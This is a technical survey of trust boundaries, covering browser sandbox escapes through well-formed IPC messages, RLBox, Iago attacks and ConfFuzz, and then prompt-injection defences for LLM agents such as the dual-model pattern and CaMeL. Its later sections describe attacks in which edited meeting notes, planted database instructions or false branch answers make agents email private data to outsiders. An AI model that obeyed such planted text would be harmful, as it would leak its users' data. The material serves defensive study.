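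The contents of a message cannot establish that the renderer is authorized to make the request. A field recording the user's consent would not help, because a hostile renderer would always set it to true. The browser process has to ask the user itself, in a dialog that the renderer does not control, and store the answer for that document.

Once the browser process shows a file dialog, the renderer hardly needs to supply a name, because the user can choose the name and folder there. The browser process can then open the file and pass the renderer a handle for writing to it. Chromium recommends a similar arrangement for temporary files. The handle works much like the capabilities that Hardy preferred. However, the browser process no longer checks the contents, so the renderer can write anything to that file. In 2022, dcheng and colleagues still listed when an unprivileged process may hold a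 writable file among the topics they had yet to cover.

### RLBox: making unchecked values a compiler error

After Mojo has unpacked and checked a file name, the rest of the program treats it as an ordinary file name. If a developer forgets to check whether the sender is allowed to use it, the code still compiles and works normally until someone abuses it. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2020) describes RLBox, a system that protects a boundary inside the renderer and makes the compiler catch many omissions of this kind.

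Firefox relies on dozens of outside libraries to decode images, sound, video and fonts, and these often have security flaws. Site isolation offers limited protection against them because pages commonly include media from other origins. Of the 500 most popular websites, 93% loaded at least one such item, with a median of 30 per site. A flaw in the decoder could let the supplier of an item take control of the page that displayed it. Narayan and colleagues therefore put each library in its own small sandbox, with separate sandboxes for different origins and types of content.

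Firefox's developers had written the surrounding code trusting the libraries, so every value the libraries returned was now a possible attack. RLBox gives these values a "tainted" type. A tainted integer takes up the same amount of memory as an ordinary one, but the compiler restricts how it can be used. The program can copy it or add to it, and the result is also tainted. If the program uses it to decide which branch to take, or passes it to a function that expects an ordinary integer, compilation fails. To remove the taint, the developer must supply a validator, a short function that checks the value and returns an ordinary one.

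Firefox's JPEG decoder, for example, gets the number of the picture's next row from the library and uses it to calculate where in memory to put the pixels. A false row number could make Firefox write outside the picture's memory. Narayan and colleagues describe two ways to write the validator. It can check that the location leaves room for a full row inside the picture, which Firefox needs to write safely, or that the row number never exceeds the picture's height, which the library is supposed to guarantee.

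RLBox automatically handles pointers, which are references to locations in memory. It checks that any pointer from the library refers to the sandbox's own memory, and the compiler rejects code that would give the library a pointer into Firefox's memory. If the library can still change a value in memory, RLBox requires the developer to copy the value before validating it or to "freeze" it so that any later change is detectable.

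### What the conversion exposed

Narayan and colleagues made numerous mistakes when they began moving libraries into sandboxes, and found many of the bugs only after they had built RLBox to look for them. Some were omissions, such as using a length from the library without checking it against the size of the data. Others were assumptions about how the library would behave, resembling problems that browser and OpenSSH developers had faced at larger boundaries.

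Firefox had stored a pointer to its own decoder in the library's data, and later read it back to find out which image it was working on. A hostile library could replace the pointer, or give two threads the same one. The fix was to keep the pointer in Firefox's own memory, just as Chromium's browser process keeps its own record of a document's origin. Firefox also let the library call certain functions, such as one for reporting errors, and relied on the library to call them at sensible times. RLBox lets developers withdraw permission for a call once it is no longer appropriate, much as the OpenSSH monitor accepted different requests at different stages of a login.

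Across six libraries, RLBox automatically handled 297 places where pointers needed translating between Firefox and a sandbox, and added 138 checks on where pointers led. It also found 100 places that needed a validator, but many could share one, so 35 validators were enough, averaging two to four lines each. Converting a library took a little over two days on average, not counting the two image libraries the team converted while building RLBox.

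### Costs and limits

Narayan and colleagues measured the overhead of two kinds of sandbox on 11 websites. One kept the library in the renderer's process and used extra instructions to confine it to its own memory. The other put the library in a separate process.

| | Same process | Separate process |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in page loading time | 3% | 13% |
| Increase in peak memory use | 25% | 18% |
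| Time for an empty call (0.02 microseconds without a sandbox) | 0.22 microseconds | 0.47 or 7.4 microseconds, depending on how the processes wait for each other |

RLBox's own checks added less than 1% to the time needed to display images, so nearly all of the slowdown came from the sandboxes. The 13% figure depended on careful tuning, including a processor core reserved for the sandboxed libraries. A simpler version with separate processes slowed page loading by 167%.

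Mozilla first shipped RLBox in Firefox 74 on Linux and Firefox 75 on the Mac, using it to sandbox Graphite, a library for an uncommon type of font. The sandbox was based on WebAssembly, a format for running compiled code safely in browsers. It made Firefox's font rendering 50% slower in a test designed to stress the library, but Narayan and colleagues judged that users would not notice, because network delays and media account for much more of a page's load time.

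The compiler can check that a validator exists, but not that it is correct. Narayan and colleagues assume in their security analysis that all validators are correct. They found writing validators the hardest part of the conversion, because the developer has to understand what each value means to the program. Developers can also remove a taint without any check by calling unsafeUnverified, which is at least easy to search for. This has legitimate uses. For example, Firefox accepts decoded pixels this way because a hostile library can only use them to show the wrong picture.

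A validator also removes the taint for every later use of the value. A row number that is safe for finding a place in memory might not be safe in another calculation, and the compiler would no longer flag it. This risk is modest for image libraries, because they need almost no authority and most of their results are numbers with clear limits. But a file name or an email address can pass a format check, and the compiler will then treat it the same as one that the sender was entitled to use.

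## Sandbox escapes by well-formed messages, 2019 to 2026

In 2019, attackers targeted the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase using Firefox flaws that Mozilla had not yet fixed. One flaw involved a message in which a renderer gave the browser process a web address. The address could be valid, but the browser process should never have opened it. Over the next six years, attackers and researchers found several more ways out of Firefox's and Chrome's sandboxes that relied on correctly formatted messages.

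### Firefox's dialog boxes

The Coinbase attack used Prompt:Open, a message that a Firefox renderer sends to show a dialog box, such as an alert, for a web page. The renderer has to send this message because Firefox handles dialog boxes in its browser process, which Mozilla calls the parent process. Mozilla's *Examining JavaScript Inter-Process Communication in Firefox* (2021) explains that the dialogs were internal pages built much like web pages, and that the message contained the address of the page to open.

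Firefox's code assumed this address belonged to one of its own dialogs, but the browser process did not check. A compromised renderer could supply the address of a web page, and the browser process would then open it outside the sandbox. A flaw that would normally have given an attacker control of only a renderer could now give them control of the browser process as well.

In a notice of 20 June, Mozilla (2019) attributed the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2019-11708, to "insufficient vetting of parameters" and credited Coinbase's security team with reporting it. Mozilla fixed it with several patches, after which the browser process opened only certain dialogs for a renderer and generally refused to load web addresses in its own process. The general refusal also covers other messages in which a developer might have made the same mistake.

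Mozilla was also replacing the system that carried such messages between pieces of JavaScript code. In the older system, any part of the browser could listen for a message by name, so the code that handled one message could be scattered across the browser. The newer system pairs each sender with one receiver, tied to a particular window or process, much as Chromium gives each document its own connection.

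In 2021, the dialog message still included the origin of the page that wanted the dialog, and a compromised renderer could put in a false one. Only debug builds of Firefox checked whether the renderer was entitled to that origin. Mozilla called this a known limitation, to be removed on the way to full site isolation. In the meantime, it paid no bounty for flaws that let one site impersonate another. Chromium's reviewers would have objected to including the origin in the message at all, since they want the browser process to look it up in its own records.

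### Chrome's file writer

*Virtually Unlimited Memory* (Brand, April 2019) describes a Chrome flaw that a stricter list of permitted values would not have prevented. Brand works at Project Zero, a Google team that searches widely used software for unknown flaws.

The message was for saving data. Chrome gives websites storage areas separate from the user's own files. To write to one, a renderer requests a file writer, which is an object in the browser process with its own connection to the renderer. Before creating it, the browser process correctly checked that the file's address was valid and that this renderer was allowed to write there.

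The renderer could then send a write request with two values, a position in the file and a reference to the data. To find the data, the browser process sent a message asking for an identifier to whatever was at the other end of the reference, which could be a renderer. While it waited for the reply, it kept a plain reference to the file writer so that it could continue the write afterwards.

But the file writer existed only as long as its connection stayed open, and the renderer could close it at any time. If the renderer did so before the reply arrived, the browser process deleted the file writer and then kept using the memory it had occupied. This error is a use-after-free, and an attacker who controls what goes into the freed memory can often take over the program.

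Brand points out that the code would have been safe if the reply had always arrived before the function finished, or if deleting the file writer had cancelled the pending work. Google fixed the flaw after Chrome version 71.0.3578.98.

Chromium's developers had been careful about the values in the message. In an older version, according to a comment in the code, only the renderer compared the position with the size of the file. The browser process now made that comparison itself, and the comment mentions that the file might still change between the check and the write. But the developers had overlooked the possibility that the renderer would destroy the file writer in the middle of a request.

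Chromium's code marks unchecked references of this kind with the label base::Unretained. Brand writes that any use of it that is not obviously correct is often worth investigating. The label is a little like RLBox's unsafeUnverified, since reviewers can at least search for it. Project Zero found some of its Chrome flaws with a fuzzer, a program that automatically tries large numbers of unusual inputs. Google also scrambles the numbers that identify Chrome's messages each time it builds a new version. Brand considers this a minor nuisance to attackers, because every renderer must have the numbers in order to work.

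### Frames that no longer exist

The file writer was one example of a wider problem with object lifetimes. Microsoft's *Yet another RenderFrameHostImpl UAF* describes a version of it that "keeps happening in the Chromium codebase".

A web page can contain other pages in frames, as when a news site includes a video from another site. For each frame, the browser process keeps a record called a RenderFrameHost. Ordinary JavaScript can add and remove frames at any time, so a website has a good deal of control over when these records are created and destroyed. Many of the objects that handle a renderer's messages use the record, for example to find the window in which to show a permission request. If an object keeps a plain reference to the record and outlasts it, the result is again a use-after-free.

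Whether an object can outlive its frame depends on what owns it. The object that gives web pages access to a device's motion sensors belongs to the frame's record, so the browser process deletes both together. Other objects own themselves and last until their connection closes, so they can keep answering messages after their frame is gone.

In April 2020, Theori's *Cleanly Escaping the Chrome Sandbox* reported a use-after-free in the browser process. The bug also affected Microsoft Edge, which is built on Chromium.

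Microsoft's own example, also from 2020, shows how a developer could follow the rules and still get this wrong. Chrome on Android phones lets a web page wait for a text message, such as one containing a one-time login code. When a frame connected to this feature, the browser process checked that the frame came from the same origin as the page around it, and treated the request as a bad message if the origins differed. The object that served the frame used a ready-made class, of the kind Chromium's reviewers recommend, that deletes the object along with the frame.

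The fault was in a helper that the object relied on. The helper belonged to the user's browser profile, which lasts much longer than any frame. Chrome created the helper once and reused it for later requests, but the helper kept a reference to the record of the first frame to use it. Chrome didn't notify the helper when that frame was gone, so a request from a different frame could make the browser process use a record it had already deleted.

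Microsoft lists two defences. An object can register to be notified when a frame disappears, then clear its reference to the frame. Chromium's developers used this method to repair an earlier flaw in the code that reports installed apps to websites. Alternatively, the object can use the ready-made class, which deletes it automatically. Both defences protect the object that receives the message, but someone still has to notice every other object that has been given a reference to the frame.

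RLBox would not have helped much with the file writer or the text-message helper, because its compiler checks track values from the untrusted side, and the stale references belonged to the browser. A memory-safe language would have helped more. A renderer could still have closed a connection at the wrong moment, but the browser process would have detected that the object was missing instead of using whatever had replaced it in memory.

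### A number that meant two things

In March 2025, the security company Kaspersky noticed a wave of infections among people who had clicked on links in personalised email invitations to the Primakov Readings, an academic forum. The invitations were sent to people at Russian media outlets, universities, government bodies and other organisations. Opening the link in Chrome was enough to infect a Windows computer. Kaspersky's *Operation ForumTroll* judged that the attackers wanted to spy on their targets and described a sandbox escape that worked "without doing anything obviously malicious or forbidden". In October, Kaspersky's *Mem3nt0 mori* traced the attackers' tools to Memento Labs, an Italian spyware company formerly called Hacking Team.

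Kaspersky never obtained the part of the attack that took over the renderer. The sandbox escape, CVE-2025-2783, used a message for passing handles between processes. On Windows, a handle is a number that is valid only within one process. Renderers don't have the rights to pass handles to each other directly, so they send them through the browser process, which asks Windows to make a copy that is valid for the recipient.

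Windows reserves a few numbers as shorthand for "the current process" or "the current thread" rather than using them as tickets. A thread is one of the sequences of instructions that a process is running. What these numbers refer to can therefore depend on which process or thread uses them. Chrome's code already rejected the number for the current process, but not the one for the current thread.

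The browser's developers had assumed that copying a handle from a renderer could only give access to something the renderer could already access. But when the browser process copied the number that means "the current thread", Windows gave it a handle to one of the browser process's threads. The browser process then passed this handle to the renderer, which could use it to take control of a program outside the sandbox.

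Checks of message format were unlikely to detect this. Kaspersky found that the attackers had included Chromium's own message libraries in their code, so their messages were built the same way as Chrome's. Google released a fix on 25 March that stops the message system from sending or receiving these special values.

The flaw's brief public description, which the security company Tenable reproduces in its database, was "Incorrect handle provided in unspecified circumstances in Mojo". An engineer at Mozilla found this odd enough to investigate, and Mozilla's *Investigate Windows Chromium pseudo handle issue* records what followed. Firefox used an older version of Mojo, so Google's patch did not apply to it directly. But Mozilla's engineers found that Firefox copied handles in a similar way and suspected that it had the same weakness. They released their own fix on 27 March, two days after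 Google's. The notice from Mozilla (2025) gives the Firefox flaw a separate number, CVE-2025-2857, and explains that a compromised renderer could have obtained "an unintentionally powerful handle" from the browser process.

Mozilla's engineers also checked the other places where Firefox copied handles from a less trusted process. They looked for cases where the browser process might harm itself by using the copy, or might hand the copy back. One place was safe because Windows would reject a handle to the wrong kind of object.

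Their tests showed that Windows was inconsistent. If one process copies the number for "the current process" from another, it gets a handle to the other process, as Microsoft documents. But if it copies the number for "the current thread", it gets a handle to one of its own threads, which Microsoft had not documented. Mozilla reported this to Microsoft and argued that Windows should refuse such requests, to protect every program. Microsoft replied that it would update the documentation, and Mozilla's engineer understood that the behaviour would not change.

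Developers must therefore add the check themselves to each Windows program that copies handles from less trusted processes. Kaspersky expects to see more flaws of this kind in other applications and in Windows' own services. This seems likely, since two of the most closely examined browsers had the same flaw.

### A connection that came back

On 22 April 2025, less than a month after Google's fix, a researcher known as Micky reported CVE-2025-4609, another flaw in how Chrome passed handles. *Chrome sandbox escape nets security researcher $250,000 reward* (Paganini, 2025) quotes Google's explanation of the cause.

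These messages were for setting up new connections. Chrome's processes can send each other connections as well as data. The browser process is the broker, which introduces processes to each other and copies handles for those that cannot do so themselves. It therefore has to track which connections lead to processes it can trust.

According to Google, an untrusted process could take a connection that the browser process had started and send it back. The browser process accepted the connection without recording that it had come from an untrusted source. If the browser process later used it to unpack another connection that contained handles, some of the browser process's own handles could leak to the untrusted process. The browser process did not check whether an untrusted process should be able to supply this connection at all, or how far to trust it afterwards.

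Google's fix covered both. Untrusted processes can no longer return new links to the broker, and on Windows a connection that arrives through another connection now inherits a record of how trusted the process is. Debian's *CVE-2025-4609* lists Chrome 136.0.7103.113, which Google released in mid-May, as the first fixed version.

The $250,000 Micky received was the highest reward in Chrome's programme, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000*. The panel that awarded it cited "a very complex logic bug" and the quality of the report, which came with a demonstration that escaped the sandbox in 70% to 80% of attempts. The panel noted that the flaw arguably depended partly on timing, which may explain the failed attempts.

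In *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, Gough, who reviews security for Chrome, describes the two flaws of 2025 as logic bugs. Gough expects that "only logic bugs will remain" once engineers have eliminated Chrome's memory errors.

*Q2 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) reports that the flaw in March also led engineers to fix structural problems in how handles are passed. In the third quarter, the Chrome Security team changed Mojo and the layer beneath it to make them "easier to use and harder to misuse". By the end of the year, the team had started a Rust rewrite of the component that records what each process may access. Rust should prevent memory errors in that component, but it will not correct a wrong record of what a process may access.

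Google published the details of CVE-2025-4609 in August, about three months after fixing it. Delays like this give users time to update, but they leave the public record for 2026 incomplete.

### Which checks failed

These flaws can be sorted by the check that would have stopped them.

| Flaw | What the browser failed to check | Kind of check | Would a stricter schema have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
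| Firefox's dialogs (CVE-2019-11708) | Whether the address was one of Firefox's own dialogs | Authority | Yes |
| Chrome's file writer (2019) | Whether the file writer still existed when the reply arrived | Timing | No |
| Chrome's text-message helper (2020) | Whether the frame still existed when the helper used its record | Timing | No |
| Special handle value (CVE-2025-2783) | Whether the number referred to something the sender already had | Meaning | Yes, if its authors had known about the value |
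| Returned connection (CVE-2025-4609) | Whether an untrusted process could supply the connection | Authority | No |

The Firefox flaw is the clearest case in which a stricter schema works. If the field can hold only a choice from a list of dialogs, a hostile renderer cannot name a web page. Any renderer may open any dialog on the list, so the browser process no longer has to decide whether a renderer may open a given address. It only has to check that the message has the right form, which generated code can do every time.

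A stricter definition of a handle could also have excluded the special value in CVE-2025-2783, and Google's fix does roughly that. But a handle can be almost any number, so the schema would have to list the forbidden values instead of the permitted ones. Such a list can include only the values its writers know about. Chrome's engineers knew about one special value but missed another, which Windows treated in a way that Microsoft had not documented. Hardy had the same objection to listing the files that a compiler must not overwrite.

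The problem in CVE-2025-4609 was who had sent the connection and where it had originally come from. The same message would have been acceptable from a trusted process. A schema could distinguish the two cases only if trusted and untrusted processes had different sets of messages, and the browser process would still need to keep track of which kind of process was at the other end.

The timing flaws fall outside the usual division into form, meaning and authority. The renderer was allowed to send the request, and the values in it were acceptable, but the state of the browser process changed between receiving the message and finishing the work. A schema cannot express this because it describes one message at a time. A different interface might still have helped. For example, if the write request had contained the data itself, the browser process would not have needed to wait for a reply from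 the renderer, although copying large amounts of data this way would be slower.

These cases are well known because someone published a detailed account of each, so they may not be typical. Many flaws are described publicly in a sentence or less. In September 2022, Google fixed one that Tenable lists as "insufficient data validation in Mojo". That sounds like a missing check of the message's form, but the description is too short to be sure. We therefore can't tell from the published cases what proportion of sandbox escapes a better schema would prevent.

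### Iago attacks

In the browser flaws, an untrusted program made a request and a trusted one mishandled it. An untrusted program can also cause harm through its replies to a trusted one. This second case is closer to the situation of an agent's privileged model, which receives replies from the quarantined model.

Checkoway and Shacham, in *Iago Attacks* (2013), studied this problem in systems that several research groups had proposed for running a trusted program on an operating system that might be malicious. One such system, Overshadow, encrypts the program's memory whenever the operating system is in control, so the operating system can neither read it nor change it unnoticed. But the program still has to request services through system calls, and the operating system chooses the replies.

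Checkoway and Shacham limited their attacker almost entirely to those replies, and mostly to single integers. They named the attacks after Iago, the villain of *Othello*, because the operating system gets the program to harm itself just by communicating with it.

Their simplest example is the process number, which an operating system gives to each running process. Overshadow's designers had considered a request for this number safe and left the reply unchecked. The Apache web server handled encrypted connections with several processes that all started with the same store of random data. Each process mixed in its own process number and the time so that they would not generate the same "random" values.

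A malicious operating system could give two processes the same number and the same time. They would then generate the same values, and the server could accept a recording of an earlier connection as if it were new, so a customer's single payment might go through several times. Even if the protection system supplied a trustworthy clock, the attack would still work within the same second.

The reply has the right type and is not implausible, because an operating system may reuse a process number after the earlier process ends. An earlier proposal had given each process a separate, secure number so that signals between processes would reach the right one. That would not necessarily have helped Apache, which used the number for a different purpose that required it never to repeat. Process numbers had no such guarantee.

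Other replies could do much more damage. Checkoway and Shacham showed that false answers to requests for memory could make any Linux program that used the standard memory allocator run code of the attacker's choice. One of their targets was a four-line program that only allocated 100 bytes of memory. They needed about 700 lines of code to turn an ordinary version of Linux into a malicious one that could carry out both this attack and another against programs that use the OpenSSL encryption library.

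They ran their experiments on ordinary Linux and did not claim to have broken Overshadow, which might have had special handling they had missed. They argued that even perfect protection of a program's memory is not enough if the program uses the operating system's replies without checking them. They concluded that such protection suits specialised programs with a limited and carefully considered interface much better than existing programs written on the assumption that the operating system is trustworthy. Later designers protected even complex programs by drastically cutting the number of system calls and checking the replies to those that remained.

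### Testing interfaces with ConfFuzz

Ten years later, Lefeuvre and colleagues measured how common such problems are when developers split an existing program into parts (*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, 2023). They built a fuzzer, ConfFuzz, that treats one part as malicious and another as its victim.

ConfFuzz works out the interface between the two parts from the debugging information that compilers can include in a program. It then starts the program and inserts its own code at each point where the parts exchange data. As the program runs, ConfFuzz changes the data on its way to the victim, including function arguments, return values and shared memory. It can simulate an untrusted library attacking the rest of the program, which Firefox uses RLBox to guard against, or the rest of the program attacking a component that holds secrets. Lefeuvre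 and colleagues point out that the program does not have to be divided already, so a developer can test a possible boundary before building it.

Researchers applied ConfFuzz to 25 popular applications and 36 possible interfaces and found 629 vulnerabilities, an average of about 17 per interface. In one demonstration, they extracted keys from OpenSSL even though the keys were in an isolated component. They also found a flaw about ten years old in sudo, a program that lets authorised users run commands with superuser rights.

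Most of the interfaces that ConfFuzz tested connected parts of a program that had always trusted each other. The results mainly show what happens when someone adds a boundary to such a program without changing the interface. Narayan and colleagues had a similar experience on a smaller scale when they moved Firefox's image libraries into sandboxes. The figures do not indicate how many flaws remain in Chrome or Firefox, whose developers designed their main interfaces with a hostile renderer in mind.

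Lefeuvre and colleagues also found no correlation between the size of an interface and its number of these vulnerabilities, and that fixing them often took more than adding simple checks. This is compatible with the advice to keep interfaces narrow, because they measured size by the number of functions, not by how much each function can pass. Thirty functions that each return a yes or no may be less useful to an attacker than a single function that returns a reference into shared memory. Removing unnecessary messages still leaves an attacker fewer places to look for a mistake, but it helps little if the remaining messages can contain almost anything.

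## The two-model pattern and what it left open, 2023 to 2025

Willison's April 2023 proposal protects the privileged model by normally preventing it from reading the quarantined model's output. The privileged model still decides what to do with that output.

At the time, the best defence was to ask the user to approve each risky action. Willison expected this to fail, because people who see many requests learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. The alternative was to bar any model that reads untrusted text from taking actions an attacker might abuse. If the model also saw private data, it could not produce links or images that point to outside sites, because the URLs could carry the data out. An assistant that followed these rules could not do most of what people want from it. With two models, only the one that reads untrusted text has to follow them.

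### The controller and its references

The design also has a controller, which is ordinary software that interacts with the user, runs both models and carries out the tool calls the privileged model requests. When untrusted text arrives, the controller stores it under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The name is an opaque reference, meaning the privileged model can pass it on but cannot see the text it stands for.

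Willison's example is a request to summarise the user's latest email:

1. The controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the latest email, to be stored as $VAR1.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores it.
4. The privileged model asks for the quarantined model to summarise $VAR1.
5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and runs the quarantined model.
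6. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that the summary is ready.
7. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model directs the whole task without reading the email or the summary. OpenSSH's monitor similarly passed along packed data from its unprivileged child without unpacking it.

The central rule is that unfiltered output from the quarantined model must never reach the privileged model. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can verify that the answer is one of them before passing it on. For example, the privileged model could receive the label "complaint" for an email and act on it. An attacker could still get the email misclassified, but could not pass their own words to the privileged model. Later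 designs extend this exception to other closed types, such as numbers.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and any new feature might accidentally leak untrusted text to the privileged model, which would undo the protection. The design also does little to protect the user. An attacker could use a hostile summary to persuade someone to copy private data into a website, even if the assistant never displays a clickable link. The privileged model also treats everything the user types as trusted, so an attacker can get around the split by tricking the user into pasting in hostile text.

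### The flaw in Bob's case

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the two-model pattern when they introduced CaMeL, a system that builds on it. Willison (2025) acknowledged in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the flaw was new to him. The case of Bob's document is adapted from DeepMind's example, in which the meeting notes contain the document's name as well as Bob's address.

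The privileged model never reads the notes, so nothing in them can add a step to its plan. But the quarantined model reads them, and an attacker who has edited them can make it return a different address. The privileged model then passes on the reference as intended, and the controller sends the document to the attacker. If the document's name also comes from the notes, the attacker may be able to choose the document too.

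The opaque reference even removes a possible safeguard, since the privileged model has no chance to notice that the address looks odd.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the split's guarantee that only the planner determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. Untrusted data can still change the functions' arguments and the values that determine which condition holds. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model.

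The guarantee still covers many attacks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or a file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so the split should generally stop it. In the other 47, the plan could already contain everything the attacker needs, as when the user asks the agent to pay a bill described in a file. These proportions come from one benchmark, and a real attacker who knows about the split can concentrate on tasks of the second kind.

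### CaMeL's labels and policies

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. The program is in a restricted form of Python, which DeepMind chose because language models already write Python well. A custom interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The program can call the quarantined model as a function, and it specifies the type of answer the model must return.

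The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values inherits their restrictions, so an address extracted from the notes is as untrusted as the notes. In the usual scheme, only people who may read both source documents may read a text derived from them (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*).

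In CaMeL, these labels are called capabilities, but they work differently from the capabilities Hardy preferred. Hardy's token is itself the permission to use a file, whereas CaMeL's label only records facts about a value, and a separate policy determines what the agent may do with it.

A policy is a Python function that receives a requested tool call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. The interpreter runs it before each call. Checking every call avoids a weakness of RLBox, where a validator clears a value for every later use. CaMeL can let the agent search the user's contacts for an address and still refuse to send anything to that address.

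The arrangement also benefits privacy. The company that runs the privileged model sees the user's request but not the notes, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own computer.

### Bob's document in CaMeL

If the user names the budget document and leaves only the address to the notes, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = ask_quarantined_model(
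    "Find Bob's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
budget = fetch_document("budget")
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=budget)
```

| Step | What the interpreter does |
|---|---|
| Find the notes | Labels them as coming from a file that every participant can edit |
| Extract the address | Requires an answer in the form of an email address, and labels it as derived from the notes |
| Fetch the budget | Labels it with the people who may read it |
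| Send the email | Gives the policy the recipient, the attachment and their labels, and sends only if the policy allows it |

In Willison's account, the policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies already recognise the address, the system sends the email without asking. Otherwise, it can ask the user for approval.

Another possible rule restricts who can receive the attachment. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that stops an agent from sending private data to anyone not authorised to read it. If the user has already shared the budget with Bob, the agent can send it to Bob's real address but not to a stranger's.

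The required type checks that the value has the form of an address, and the policy checks that the recipient may read the budget, but neither checks that the address is Bob's. If someone replaced it with the address of another colleague who may read the budget, the email would go to the wrong person without breaking either rule. If Bob works elsewhere and has never received anything from the user, the software can't distinguish his address from an attacker's. The user then has to decide, but only whether to send a particular file to a particular address.

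### Where labels go missing

CaMeL's policies can work only if the labels are right. Garby and colleagues studied the interpreter and found several places where it loses track.

- When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, the result can count as trusted.
- When a program changes a variable only if some secret condition holds, the interpreter updates the variable's label only if the change happens. If it does not happen, the variable still reveals something about the secret but keeps its public label.
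- When a program fails, CaMeL tries again, using a loop that runs outside the interpreter and tracks no labels. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal it a little at a time.

DeepMind's team knew about the danger in the retry loop and censored the error messages that pass through it, but this gives no formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues built a system in which every operation, including the retry loop, carries labels forward. The agent first runs its program on artificial data, so it can correct mistakes before it handles any untrusted text.

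Labels can also disappear between agents. Willison warned in 2023 about feeding one model's output into another, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the problem persists even when every agent uses CaMeL. They tested a coordinating agent that gets job applicants' details from a database agent and asks a third agent to send a summary to a colleague. The coordinator's privileged model never sees the summary, but the third agent treats the coordinator as its user and receives the summary as part of its instructions, so the third agent's privileged model reads it. Instructions planted in the database made the third agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider.

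The fix gave agents two separate channels for passing information to each other. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything derived from a tool's output. The other carries data, which the receiving agent's privileged model handles only by reference, with the labels intact. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and never with the fix. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accounted for nearly all the successful attacks without CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may only reflect the particular attacks in the test.

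Even with perfect labels, a CaMeL policy checks only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing. A policy on a single call cannot naturally express this rule, just as a browser's message schema cannot express what should happen between two messages. CaMeL may also detect a forbidden step only after carrying out most of the plan. Since the plan is a program, Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT can check it against rules about the whole sequence of calls before any tool runs. If the plan fails the check, CaMeLoT can ask the privileged model to repair it.

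### Tasks that CaMeL cannot complete

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies switched off and on.

| Model | Tasks completed without policies | Tasks completed with policies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (66.7%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (70.8%) | 18 of 48 (37.5%) |

Attacks succeeded in none of the 588 attacked runs that finished with policies on, and in 5 of 622 with policies off. The policies reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half and prevented only a few attacks that the split had missed. But the attacks came from a fixed set, and attacks designed specifically to alter data might succeed much more often against an agent without policies.

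Two of the five successful attacks involved a task that the split should have protected. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the privileged model wrote a program that would use whichever tool the file called for. The program followed the request, but it let whoever wrote the file control the agent's actions. Control-flow integrity gives little protection if the plan itself lets untrusted text choose the actions.

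Planning without seeing the data reduces task completion even when there are no policies. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate on a set of multi-step professional tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average drop was 13.4 points. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it, so the team first had to document the exact format of every tool's output.

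Better planning cannot let CaMeL complete data-dependent tasks such as the to-do list, because its programs can contain branches only for outcomes that the privileged model foresaw. FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, lets the planner read untrusted text but then limits the planner's later actions.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are an especially hard case because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster and colleagues had the privileged model plan for situations the agent might find, such as a cookie notice or a browser that is already open. These plans averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for AgentDojo tasks. The split agent retained up to 57% of a strong model's performance with five attempts at each task, and 28% with one.

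Policies are also hard to write for these agents. A request to send an email has a clear meaning, but the effect of a click at a given position depends on what is on the screen. An attacker can also exploit the branches in a plan. If the plan asks the quarantined model whether a cookie notice is visible, a false "yes" can make the agent follow steps that the planner wrote for a different situation. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

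### Writing policies and approving exceptions

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. DeepMind's paper lists this as a limitation, and in the same section describes prompt injection as "not fully solved". Willison was uneasy about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. He had worked on application security for two decades and still had trouble with them himself.

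If the policies are too strict, the system has to ask the user about more exceptions, which brings back the problem that Willison hoped to avoid in 2023. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides some evidence of how poorly users review such requests. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

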